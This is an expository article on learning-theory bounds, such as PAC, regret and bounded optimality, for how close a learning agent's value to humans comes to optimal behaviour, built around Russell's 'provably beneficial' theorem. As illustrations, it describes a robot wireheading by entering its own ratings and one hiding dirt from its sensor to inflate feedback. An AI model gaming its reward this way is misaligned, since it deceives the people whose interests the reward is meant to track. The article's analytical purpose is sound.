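# Bounds on the gap between a learning agent's value to humans and optimal behaviour

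## The theorem Stuart Russell proposed, and its parts

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, receives a signal about how well it is doing, and adjusts its later choices to raise that signal. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well such programs can do. Its typical result is a bound, which limits how far an agent's performance can fall below some standard, given stated assumptions about the agent, its data and its environment. Most of these bounds apply to performance as measured by the signal. For AI safety, the important quantity is the value of the agent's behaviour to the humans it affects, which the signal may track well, badly or not at all.

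In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell described the kind of bound he would like to see on this second quantity. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. His description is one long sentence in the chapter "Provably Beneficial AI", and he describes "provably beneficial" as "an aspiration rather than a promise".

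### The sentence in *Human Compatible*

The sentence starts with a machine made of components A, B and C, with fixed connections among them and to the environment. In a domestic robot, A might recognise objects, B might plan and C might move the arm. Each component contains a learning algorithm, and these algorithms "optimize internal feedback rewards". The rewards are signals that the designers build into the machine, such as a score for naming an object correctly. Nothing in the setup makes them match what a person wants. Russell then leaves a space in square brackets for "a few more conditions", and much of the difficulty would lie in those conditions.

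The conclusion is that, "with very high probability", the behaviour of the machine as a whole would be "very close in value (for humans)" to the best behaviour that any machine could achieve with the same computing power and physical equipment. The words "for humans" matter most. The components optimise their own feedback rewards, but the result would be judged by its worth to people, so a proof has to connect the two.

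Russell asks for the best achievable behaviour rather than optimal behaviour, because optimality is almost certainly computationally infeasible. He gives the example of the board game Go. There is good reason to believe that no physical machine could play it perfectly in a practical amount of time, and acting perfectly in the real world is harder still. He therefore compares the machine only with others that have equal resources, a standard called bounded optimality.

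He next explains the hedges "very high" and "very close", which are there because learning from data usually can't deliver more. Suppose a machine is learning to play roulette for someone and the ball lands on zero forty times in a row. The machine could reasonably conclude that the table is rigged, and bet accordingly. But a fair wheel with 37 pockets can also produce this run, with a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10⁶². That chance is negligible, but real learners work with weaker evidence, and their chance of seeing a misleading run is far larger. His last comment is that people are a long way from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines working in the real world.

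Russell says the main point is that the theorem should hold "regardless of how smart the components become". This demanding condition rules out any argument that a machine is safe because its planner is too weak to find harmful plans. It also raises the standard as the hardware improves. A faster processor makes better behaviour achievable, so the machine has to become more useful to people just to stay equally close to the best achievable behaviour.

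### A household robot

Learning theorists' terms for this are easier to follow with the example of a robot that looks after a small house. Once a minute, the robot registers the condition of the house and picks an action: vacuum, wash up, recharge, ask the resident a question, or wait. The result depends partly on chance. For example, a plate usually survives being washed but occasionally breaks.

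The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the possible conditions of the house), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at every step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's action in each state, and it may involve chance.

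The true reward scores each minute by its worth to the resident, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot cannot read it. The feedback reward is the signal the robot receives and learns from, perhaps a dirt sensor's reading combined with ratings the resident taps into a phone. In the slides *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell argues that a machine should treat a human's reward signal as information about the objective, not as the objective itself. On that view, a high rating is evidence that the resident is pleased. A robot that treats the rating as the goal has an incentive to take the phone and enter high ratings itself, a failure researchers call wireheading.

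The value of a policy is the total reward that the robot can expect to collect by following it. Since the robot never stops, theorists usually apply a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. With a discount of 0.99, the value of policy π under the true reward r is

V(π, r) = expected sum of r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + 0.99³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward in the first minute, r₁ in the second, and so on. A robot that earned the full reward of 1 in every minute would have a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Values in this house therefore run from 0 to 100.

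Judging the robot requires a comparator, meaning a behaviour to measure it against. For now, the comparator is the policy with the highest true value in the MDP. The gap is the comparator's value minus the robot's. If the best policy has a value of 90 and the robot's has a value of 84, the gap is 6. Regret is the sum of the gaps while the robot learns. A robot that revises its policy every night and has gaps of 40, 25 and 10 on its first three days has a regret of 75 over those days. Theorists look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than time, because the average gap then shrinks towards zero.

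### What a high-probability bound covers

Mathematicians would replace Russell's "very close" and "very high probability" with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). The claim is then that the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability of a larger gap is at most δ. Learning theorists have used claims of this form for decades and call them "probably approximately correct".

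Suppose someone proves that the household robot's gap is at most 3 with probability at least 0.95. The probability usually refers to chance in training, meaning which situations came up in the data and which random choices the algorithm made. If a thousand robots of the same design were trained independently, on average at least 950 of them would end up within 3 points of the best policy. The gaps of the other 50 or so could be anything up to 100. The average gap could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.85, with the unlucky 5% contributing more than half of that figure. Cutting δ to 0.001 lowers this maximum to about 3.1. Nothing identifies the unlucky robots, and each of them, like the roulette player after forty zeros, has strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

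Even a lucky robot may do serious damage, because value is an average over what might happen. A gap of 3 could mean a loss of 0.03 every minute from slightly dusty shelves, or a 3% chance of burning the house down at the start and perfect service otherwise. If the resident regards the fire as worse than losing all of the robot's service, the true reward has to reflect that, and its scale has to extend far below 0.

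The discount factor also matters. With one step per minute and a factor of 0.99, everything that happens after the first day carries about one part in two million of the total weight, so a robot that slowly ruins the floorboards over a year can easily satisfy the bound. A factor closer to 1 gives later events more weight, but it also widens the range of possible values and makes small errors per step add up to a larger total.

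The claim is relative to the best policy in the MDP. If that policy is worth only 20, because the robot has one weak arm and the house has four floors, then a robot worth 17 meets the standard.

Theoretical results of this form exist for value to humans. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define a "probably approximately aligned" policy as one whose gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ from any given state. The reward in their MDP is the welfare of a society, which the agent estimates by asking a sample of citizens how satisfied they would be in the states it foresees. The agent uses a world model to predict the results of each action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists, and that a planning algorithm can compute it, provided that the world model is accurate enough for every state and action.

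The theorem requires the model's error to stay below ε²(1 − γ)⁴/(8W²), where γ is the discount and W is the width of the value scale. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the robot, with ε = 3, γ = 0.99 and W = 100, this limit is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹², so no predicted probability can be wrong by as much as one in a million. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. A cruder model might therefore do, though the proof doesn't guarantee it.

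The phrase "from any given state" in their definition also matters, because a guarantee that holds for each state separately is weaker than one that holds for all states at once. With δ = 0.01 and a thousand states, the weaker guarantee allows the inequality to fail in about ten states on average.

### Splitting the gap into three terms

The robot optimises a different reward from the one people judge it by. A short piece of algebra separates the damage caused by this mismatch from the damage caused by imperfect learning.

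Write r for the true reward and f for the feedback reward. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, and let π̂ be the policy that the robot has learned. The gap is V(π*, r) − V(π̂, r). Now add and subtract two further quantities, the values of the same two policies under the feedback reward. Nothing changes in the total, and the terms regroup as follows:

V(π*, r) − V(π̂, r)
= [V(π*, r) − V(π*, f)] + [V(π*, f) − V(π̂, f)] + [V(π̂, f) − V(π̂, r)]

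The first bracket, V(π*, r) − V(π*, f), is the reward error at the best policy, or how much the feedback underrates the behaviour that people would most want. The middle bracket is the learning error, which compares the two policies by the feedback reward alone. The final bracket is the reward error at the learned policy, or how much the feedback overrates what the robot actually does.

This is an identity, so it needs no assumption about the size of any term. Bounds come from limiting the terms one at a time. Suppose that the feedback reward never differs from the true reward by more than 0.01 in any state, whatever the action. Then for every policy the two values differ by at most

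0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99² × 0.01 + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

Each reward-error term is therefore at most 1 on the scale of 100, so the gap is at most 2 plus the learning error. The learning error is at most the difference between the highest feedback value any policy could earn and the robot's feedback value, and ordinary learning theory bounds this difference. If the robot gets within 1 point of that maximum with probability 0.95, the gap is at most 3 with probability 0.95, as claimed in the example above.

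A robot that optimises the feedback reward exactly has a learning error of zero or less, since no policy, including π*, can beat it on that reward. The gap is then at most 2. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves a more general form of this case in three lines. It shows that if an estimate of value is within ε of the truth for every policy, then the policy with the highest estimate falls at most 2ε short of the best. The errors in that paper come from hidden factors that distort the data rather than from a faulty reward, but the proof does not depend on their source.

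The first two household robot cases below stay within the limit of 0.01 per minute, and the third breaks it by a wide margin.

| Case | V(π*, r) | V(π*, f) | V(π̂, f) | V(π̂, r) | Sum of the three terms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback is 0.01 too high for everything | 51 | 52 | 52 | 51 | −1 + 0 + 1 | 0 |
| Feedback is 0.01 too low for the best routine and 0.01 too high for a rival | 51 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 |
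| Robot sweeps dirt under the rug, where the sensor misses it | 90 | 85 | 98 | 30 | 5 − 13 + 68 | 60 |

When the feedback is too generous by the same amount everywhere, the errors cancel and the robot still picks the best routine. It can lose value only when the errors differ between policies. In the middle row, the feedback is too high for one routine and too low for the other, so the two tie, and a robot that picks the worse one loses the full 2 points. The bound of 2 therefore can't be lowered without knowing more about the errors.

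The rug case matters for Russell's demand about smart components because better learning can lower only the middle term. The learning error there is −13, so the robot has learned extremely well and found a policy that beats the best policy by 13 points on the feedback reward. Better learning doesn't reduce the error in the feedback. It may even raise the last term, because a stronger optimiser searches more policies and settles on one with a high feedback score, which is where the flattered policies are. A bound that holds however capable the learner becomes has to limit the flattery for every policy the learner might find. The limit of 0.01 per minute does this because it covers every state and action. No such limit is available in the rug case, where the worst error per minute must be at least 0.68. The same arithmetic would then give a bound of at least 136 on a scale of 100, which theorists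 call vacuous. On this scale the two reward-error terms become vacuous as soon as the error per minute reaches 0.5.

The identity can also give a lower bound on the gap. *Position* (2025), which argues for an "antifragile" approach to AI safety, uses it this way and calls it the "standard three-term decomposition". Instead of two rewards, the paper compares the true environment with the one the agent perceives, which lacks some rare catastrophe. If the agent's policy scores 30 points higher in the perceived environment than in the true one, and the other two terms can offset at most 5 of those points, the gap is at least 25.

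Researchers use the same split on more realistic learners. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs, usually from a language model, and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. By chance, the comparisons might be misleading, which would affect both reward-error terms, or the data for improving the policy might be, which would affect the learning error. The proof allows each failure a probability of δ/2. The chance that at least one occurs is then at most δ, whether or not the two are independent, and if neither occurs, all three limits hold. Failure probabilities add up like this in any proof with several uncertain steps, so a machine with many learning parts needs a very small δ for each.

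The split also applies to regret. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) studies a learner whose losses (negative rewards) may change from one round to the next. It divides the regret into the learner's estimation error, the regret on the estimated losses, and the comparator's estimation error. These terms are the same three brackets, summed over the rounds.

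One can also replace π* with any other comparator, such as the best program that fits on the robot's own processor, which is closer to what Russell has in mind. The identity still holds, since it uses only addition and subtraction. But the argument that an exact optimiser has no positive learning error then works only if the optimiser could have chosen the comparator.

The calculation assumes one true reward function that stays the same throughout the comparison. If two residents of a house disagree about the thermostat, V(π, r) has no meaning until someone decides how to weigh their preferences. Berdoz and Wattenhofer average the utilities of all members of society, and they assume that neither the membership nor anyone's utilities ever change. Russell begins with one human and one robot and takes human preferences to be roughly coherent and more or less stable, but he regards their changeability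 as a serious challenge to the whole idea. If living with the robot changes what the resident wants, the two values in the gap may come from different reward functions, and the difference between them would then not measure a loss to any particular person.

The middle bracket also requires one learner with one feedback reward f, because it uses f to compare two policies. Russell's machine has three learners, with separate rewards for A, B and C, so there is no obvious f to use. Its behaviour results from all three optimisations at once, and the planner's reward may depend on the object recogniser's output.

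## How quickly a learner approaches the best policy for the reward it sees

Suppose the household robot has a correct feedback reward, so that f and r are the same function. Both reward-error terms in the split are then zero, and the whole gap is learning error. The robot still has to find out what each action does in each state, and while it tries things out it gives up the reward it could have earned by doing what already seems to work. Bounds on the learning error are largely bounds on the reward lost during this exploration.

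### Counting the bad steps

Early convergence theorems put no limit on the reward an agent loses while learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, converges to the optimal values if it visits every state infinitely often, but this doesn't guarantee anything about its performance over a finite period. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a finite limit for general MDPs, using an algorithm called E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit").

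In an unfamiliar state, E³ takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough for its estimates to be reliable, it marks the state as known. It keeps a model of the known states that treats everything outside them as a single state with no reward. From a known state, it computes one plan to earn as much reward as possible within the known states and another to leave them as quickly as possible.

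The proof depends on a lemma that at least one of the two plans is always worth following. If the best policy for the whole house earns nearly all of its reward in known states, the first plan can do almost as well. If it doesn't, it must have a fair chance of leaving the known states, and then the second plan can leave them too. Each escape adds data about an unfamiliar state, and the house has a finite number of states, so the robot finishes exploring after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the planning horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. The number of tries a state needs before E³ treats it as known grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, so halving ε multiplies it by sixteen.

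Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general measure, the number of steps on which an agent is exploring rather than exploiting. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) use his definition in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, counting the steps at which the value of the agent's current policy from its current state is more than ε below the optimal value from that state. An algorithm is "PAC-MDP" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this count stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

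Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on bad steps is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) for R-MAX, which estimates every transition probability. For Delayed Q-learning, which stores only one value for each state and action, it is SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). For a house simplified to 20 states and 4 actions, still with γ = 0.99 and ε = 3, the formulas give about 6 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ bad steps. At one step per minute, the smaller figure is more than 100 million years. The definition doesn't limit how bad a bad step can be or when it comes, so a robot could work well for a decade and then perform terribly for a week.

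Measuring the robot's performance "from the state it is in" also leaves out its earlier mistakes. If it floods the kitchen and then mops as well as anyone could, it counts as acting optimally once it starts mopping. Kearns and Singh accept a standard of this kind for discounted rewards because discounting leaves no way to make up for what they call "youthful mistakes". They ask only that the learner end up with a policy that is nearly optimal from the state it is then in.

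### From bad steps to regret

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) judge a learner by the total reward it collects, without discounting. They write ρ* for the average reward per step that the best policy earns in the long run, and define the regret after T steps as Tρ* minus the learner's total reward. If a robot floods the kitchen while learning, the reward it loses still counts towards its regret after it has learned to avoid floods.

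Dividing a regret bound by the number of steps T turns it into a PAC bound. If the regret is at most C√T, the average loss per step is at most C/√T, which drops below ε once T exceeds C²/ε². Converting a PAC bound into a regret bound gives a weaker result. Jaksch and colleagues start from the guarantee that R-MAX's average reward comes within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/ε³ steps, say K/ε³. Setting T = K/ε³ gives ε = (K/T)^(1/3) and a regret of εT = K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This is still sublinear, but after 10¹² steps T^(2/3) is 10⁸, while √T is 10⁶. The conversion also requires ε to shrink as T grows. An algorithm tuned to one fixed ε may lose ε on every step forever, in which case its regret grows linearly.

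### Optimism in UCRL2

Jaksch and colleagues prove a √T bound, up to a logarithm, for an algorithm called UCRL2. It works in rounds, each with four steps.

1. The robot counts how often it has taken each action in each state, what reward it received and which state came next. The averages are its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities.
2. It puts a margin around each estimate. After N tries of an action, the true transition probabilities may differ from the estimated ones by a total of up to √(14 S log(2At/δ)/N), where t is the number of steps so far. Every MDP that fits within all the margins counts as plausible, and the true one is very probably among them.
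3. It searches the plausible MDPs for the one that offers the highest average reward, and finds a policy that is nearly optimal there. To do this, it shifts as much probability as the margin allows to the most valuable next state and takes it away from the least valuable ones.
4. It follows that policy until, for some state and action, the tries in this round equal all the tries in earlier rounds. Then it starts again with the new data.

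The margins are very wide at first. With 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, a robot that has been running for a million minutes must have tried an action about 1,300 times in a state before the margin rules anything out. After 10,000 tries, the robot can still plan as if the best outcome were 36 percentage points more likely than it has observed.

Planning on optimistic assumptions works because the robot acts on them. Suppose it has hardly ever asked the resident a question. In some plausible MDP, asking leads straight to a state where every minute earns the full reward of 1, so the robot asks. If that guess was right, the robot has lost nothing. If the resident only shrugs, the robot records the response and the margin narrows, and after enough shrugs the optimistic MDP is no longer plausible. A pessimistic robot with the same data might assume that questions end badly, so it would never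 ask and never collect the observation that could correct the assumption.

The mathematical argument follows the same reasoning. As long as the true MDP is plausible, the average reward in the chosen MDP is at least ρ*, apart from a small tolerance in the computation. The robot's loss is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimated its own policy. An overestimate can come only from states and actions that the policy uses, and the robot collects new data on those as it follows the policy.

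To turn this into a number, Jaksch and colleagues introduce the diameter D of an MDP, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. Starting in a good state can be worth at most D more than starting in a bad one, because the robot could move to the good state and miss at most 1 point of reward per step on the way. Misplacing a probability p therefore adds at most pD to the overestimate. On a visit to a state-action pair that the robot has already tried N times, the overestimate is then at most about D√(14 S log(2AT/δ))/√N. The sum of 1/√N over all visits to all S × A pairs is at most 2.42 × √(SAT), so the bound on the total overestimate grows as DS√(AT) times the square root of the logarithm. The factor S combines a √S from the width of the margins with a √S from the number of pairs.

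After collecting the smaller terms, they obtain the full bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T above 1 at once,

regret ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)).

### The bound in numbers

The table shows the bound divided by the number of steps for the simplified house, with a diameter of 10 and the same 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 1 per step on average, apart from chance fluctuations.

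| Steps | Time at one step per minute | Bound on average regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 190 years | 6.3 |
| 4.7 × 10⁹ | 8,900 years | 1.0 |
| 10¹⁰ | 19,000 years | 0.69 |
| 10¹² | 1.9 million years | 0.075 |

For a house with 20 states, the bound is still vacuous after 190 years, and it limits the average loss to less than a tenth of the reward scale only after more than a million years. The robot could learn faster than the bound guarantees, because the proof covers the worst MDP of this size and rounds upwards at many points. Strehl and colleagues warn that their own worst-case bounds can be too conservative for the MDPs that people meet in practice.

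Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret. Every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT) on some MDP, provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S and T is at least DSA. The simplified house has too few actions and too small a diameter to meet these conditions, but it would meet them with 10 actions and a diameter of 30. In that case, at 10¹² steps, the lower bound is about one millionth per step, while the upper bound for UCRL2 is 0.36 per step, some 300,000 times higher.

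The hard MDP consists of many linked copies of a pair of states, an idle state with no reward and a good state with a reward of 1 per step. Every action in each idle state has the same small chance of leading to its good state, except for one action in one copy, whose chance is slightly higher. The learner has to find that action, but its advantage is so small that T steps are not enough to find it reliably. This is true for any algorithm, so √T is the best possible rate when the MDP can be chosen to suit T.

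In a fixed MDP, regret can eventually grow much more slowly. A second theorem by Jaksch and colleagues limits UCRL2's expected regret to 34² × D²S²A log(T)/g plus a constant that depends on the MDP, where g is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best. If g is 0.1 in the simplified house, the logarithmic term is 5.1 × 10¹⁰ at 10¹² steps, compared with 7.5 × 10¹⁰ from the main bound, and the difference grows with more steps. But the house has 4²⁰ (about 10¹²) policies with average rewards between 0 and 1, so g is likely to be far smaller than 0.1.

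Later researchers closed much of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, use tighter margins where outcomes vary little, which reduces the regret to the order of √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) claims √(DSAT) up to logarithms for another variant, which would match the lower bound. In the simplified house, moving from DS√(AT) to √(DSAT) divides the bound by √200, or about 14, and the number of steps by about 200, if the hidden constants are no worse. The early phase also matters, because a new robot gains little from a rate that is better only at 10¹² steps. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that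 its algorithm, UCRL3, gets through this phase about ten times sooner than UCRL2.

### What the proof uses

The Markov assumption has to hold for the states the robot observes. If plates break more often when the resident is in a hurry, and the robot can't tell when the resident is hurrying, its counts mix two situations. More data would then narrow the margins around an average that may be wrong for both. Kearns and Singh list the need for observed states as a caveat to their result, and UCRL2 relies on the same assumption.

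The bound also assumes that the house stays the same. Jaksch and colleagues relax this a little with a version of UCRL2 that discards its data and restarts at set intervals. If the MDP has ℓ versions over time, the regret against the best policy for each version is at most 65 × ℓ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × DS√(A log(T/δ)). For ten versions of the simplified house, this bound is vacuous until about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps. If the house changes every day, ℓ grows in proportion to T and the bound never becomes informative.

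UCRL2 also has to see a reward on every step, and its bound limits the loss to people only if that reward is correct.

Mistakes have to be recoverable as well. UCRL2 needs a finite diameter, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other, including back from wherever an experiment has left it. It doesn't need a reset that returns the robot to a starting state, as some earlier algorithms do. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, and so does a state that the robot can never enter. If the attic is permanently locked, UCRL2 treats it as offering the full reward and treats every action as having some tiny chance of leading there. No finite number of failures rules this out, and Jaksch and colleagues note that the algorithm can keep trying to reach such a state without ever finding the best policy. They point to a later algorithm, REGAL.C, that avoids the problem if it is given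 in advance a limit on how much the starting state can matter.

The hardest requirement to meet is a small state space. If the robot tracks thirty objects, each either in its place or not, there are 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. Jaksch and colleagues show that the diameter is always at least log_A S − 3, which here is 12. Even with this minimum diameter, the UCRL2 bound stays vacuous until about 5 × 10²⁵ steps.

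### State spaces too large to count

Telling the learner something about the house in advance can reduce these numbers. In the analysis by Strehl and colleagues, the designer can supply an upper limit on the value of each action in each state. R-MAX's count then excludes actions whose limit is well below the optimum, because the robot never needs to try them. They also mention that the saving can be exponential in MDPs with a known structure. For example, if each of the thirty objects depends on only a few others, the robot can learn thirty small tables instead of one with a billion rows.

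Kakade's thesis gives a bound that does not depend on the number of states. The learner looks for a good policy within a restricted class instead of the best of all policies, and the bound depends on the complexity of that class. Earlier algorithms by Kearns, Mansour and Ng already did this with a simulator that can start from any state, but the data they need grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Even if it only doubled with each step, a horizon of 100 steps would multiply it by about 10³⁰. The data Kakade's algorithms need is polynomial in the horizon, in exchange for a weaker guarantee that covers a policy's performance from a chosen distribution of starting states.

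Another approach, function approximation, restricts the value functions. The learner computes values from features of the state, using a formula or a neural network instead of a table. The optimistic argument still applies. The learner keeps every candidate function that fits its data, acts on the most favourable one, and discards it if the results are worse than it predicted. How quickly it learns depends on how many times this can happen before a good candidate is left. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) names two measures that researchers use here in place of the number of states.

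The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which a learner that knows the values of all the earlier situations can still be wrong about the next one. If the value is a weighted sum of ten features, the dimension is roughly ten, however many states the house has, because ten suitable observations determine the ten weights. Bellman-type ranks apply a similar idea to consistency over time. A correct value function must match the next reward plus the value of the next state, and the rank is the number of independent ways the candidate functions can fail to do so. When the rank is low, one failed plan rules out many candidates.

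Using either measure usually means assuming that the class contains the optimal value function, or something close to it, which wasn't necessary with the table of states. If none of the robot's ten features records whether the gas is on, the robot may quickly settle on the best weights for its features and still leave the gas on.

### From training to deployment

All of these results measure the robot's performance in the environment where it learns. A manufacturer would more likely train it in a simulator or a test house before selling it. Qian and colleagues bound the loss that this change of environment can add, even when the robot has a correct reward.

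They consider episodes of H steps. At each step they take the value of the best action minus the value of the action that the robot chose, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and then add these losses up over the episode. If no restriction on the policies rules out the best action, the losses add up to the robot's gap, since each one records how much achievable reward the robot gave up at that step. The bound limits the difference between this total in deployment and its average over the training episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most the sum of five terms:

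- 2L_s H × W₀, for a change in where episodes start;
- 2H² L_s (L_p + 1) × W, for a change in what actions do;
- 2L_Π H √(2 log A), for changes in the policy during training;
- four times the Rademacher complexity of the value functions, summed over the H steps;
- 6H² √(log(4H/δ)/(2T)), for the limited number T of training episodes.

W₀ and W are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The Ls limit how sharply values and state distributions can respond to changes. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise on the states the robot has seen, so it is high for a very flexible network.

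Only the final term is certain to vanish with unlimited training. For episodes of 20 steps with 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the largest possible total loss is 210, and the final term falls below 21 after about 48,000 episodes. The policy term is about 67 × L_Π for any amount of training, so the bound is vacuous if L_Π exceeds roughly 3.2. If L_s and L_p are both 1, a shift of W = 0.01 in the effects of actions adds another 16 to the bound. This addition grows with the square of the episode length H, so it would be a hundred times as large for episodes ten times as long.

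The proof also assumes that the states visited in different episodes are independent. A learner that changes its policy in response to earlier episodes makes them dependent, so the theorem fits actual training only approximately. A small difference between training and deployment loss also doesn't show that the robot is good, since it may do equally badly in both. The training loss has to be low too, and measuring it requires the optimal values, which the robot doesn't have. Qian and colleagues allow it to use learned values within ε of the optimal ones, which adds another 2Hε to the bound.

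The experiments tested the theory with a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, on two small grid worlds called Taxi and Cliff Walking. The environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training but not in deployment. The measured difference grew as the share of random actions in training rose from 0% to 70%, which is consistent with the shift terms. The results are less clear for regularisation, which penalises large network weights and should reduce the complexity term. The strongest penalty cut the average difference from 35 to 15 in Taxi and from 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking. But in Taxi a penalty ten thousand times weaker did almost as well, at 16, and in Cliff Walking the five penalties, from strongest to weakest, gave differences of 150, 204, 168, 207 and 163. With only five runs per setting, these results only weakly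 support the claim that the experiments are "in full agreement" with the theory.

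## Which optimum to compare with, given limited computation

The regret bounds for UCRL2 ignore the time that the robot spends computing. In the model, nothing in the house changes while the algorithm plans each round, but in a real kitchen the milk could boil over during that time. The bounds also ignore the time needed to compute the comparator, which is the best policy in the MDP however long it would take to find.

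Russell's proposed theorem avoids this problem by using bounded optimality, which compares the machine with the best behaviour its own resources allow. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines this standard precisely by separating an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it.

### Agent functions and agent programs

An agent function assigns an action to every possible history of observations. An agent program is code that runs on a particular machine M. In each time step, M executes a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action, which may be to do nothing if the program is still computing. Every program therefore produces one agent function on M, but for most agent functions no program can output the right actions on time. A function can be computable, meaning that some program eventually gives the right answers, and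 still be infeasible on M.

In tournament chess, for example, a program could in principle search every line of play to the end of the game and then choose the best move. Russell and Subramanian say that this search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would lose on time.

They define a bounded-optimal program as

l_opt = the program l, among all those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

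where **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the program's expected value across them. Some program always meets this definition, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many. Finding it is harder. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best one for chess.

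They also considered choosing the best computation for each decision separately. But making that choice also takes computation, and it is often harder than the original decision. A designer can instead choose a program once and use it for many decisions.

### One mail sorter and four comparators

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail sorter as their example. The sorter reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the sorter has finished, it must act on the best answer it has. The sorter has a set of rules, such as neural networks of different sizes, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on the rule's output. A program is a fixed sequence of these rules.

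In one of their examples, rule r₁ takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, r₂ takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and r₃ takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running r₁ and then r₂ has an expected quality of 0.25, and no other sequence has a higher one. The sorter finishes r₁ in time with probability 0.8, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It finishes r₂, after 7 seconds in total, with probability 0.3, and this raises the quality by 0.3, which adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Running r₃ alone has an expected quality of only 0.21, because it usually finishes too late.

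The table compares this sorter with four standards, assuming that a letter in the correct bin is worth 1 and that every address is legible.

| Comparator | Value | Gap of the sorter running r₁, then r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The correct bin for every letter, immediately | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The best of the three rules, if rules took no time | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| The best sequence on a machine four times faster | 0.58 | 0.33 |
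| The best sequence on this machine | 0.25 | 0 |

The top row compares the sorter with the unrestricted optimum. The row below it uses the best policy in a class, the kind of comparator in Kakade's thesis, but still ignores computing time. Only the bottom row corresponds to Russell's theorem, and by that standard the sorter is perfect, although it earns a quarter of what the post office would like. An engineer can see from the zero that rearranging these rules won't help, while the 0.33 is a reason to buy a faster processor. Another possible comparator is a mentor, a supervisor the machine can ask what to do.

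Russell and Subramanian find the best sequence in general by filling in a table that records, for each rule and each possible finishing time, the value of the best sequence that ends with that rule at that time. Adding a better rule to the end of a sequence raises its value by the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline hasn't yet arrived. With 40 rules that each take a different whole number of seconds from 1 to 40, filling in the table takes on the order of a million steps, whereas there are about a trillion sequences in increasing order of quality. In a simulation with 40 such networks, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network at six letters per minute, the arrival rate that suited both, with no extra hardware.

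The construction covers environments made of separate episodes, where sorting one letter has no effect on the next. It allows for a known deadline, a fixed cost per second, or a random deadline that the machine notices when it arrives. In the first two cases the best program is a single rule. With a random deadline it can be a sequence of rules. Russell and Subramanian cite a result by John Binder that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to find the best sequence, if each query reveals the deadline's distribution at only one point in time. An approximation scheme can get as close to the best sequence as the designer likes in polynomial time. The construction doesn't cover a household robot, because what the robot does today, such as leaving a plate on the floor, affects what it faces tomorrow.

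### Allowing a faster machine

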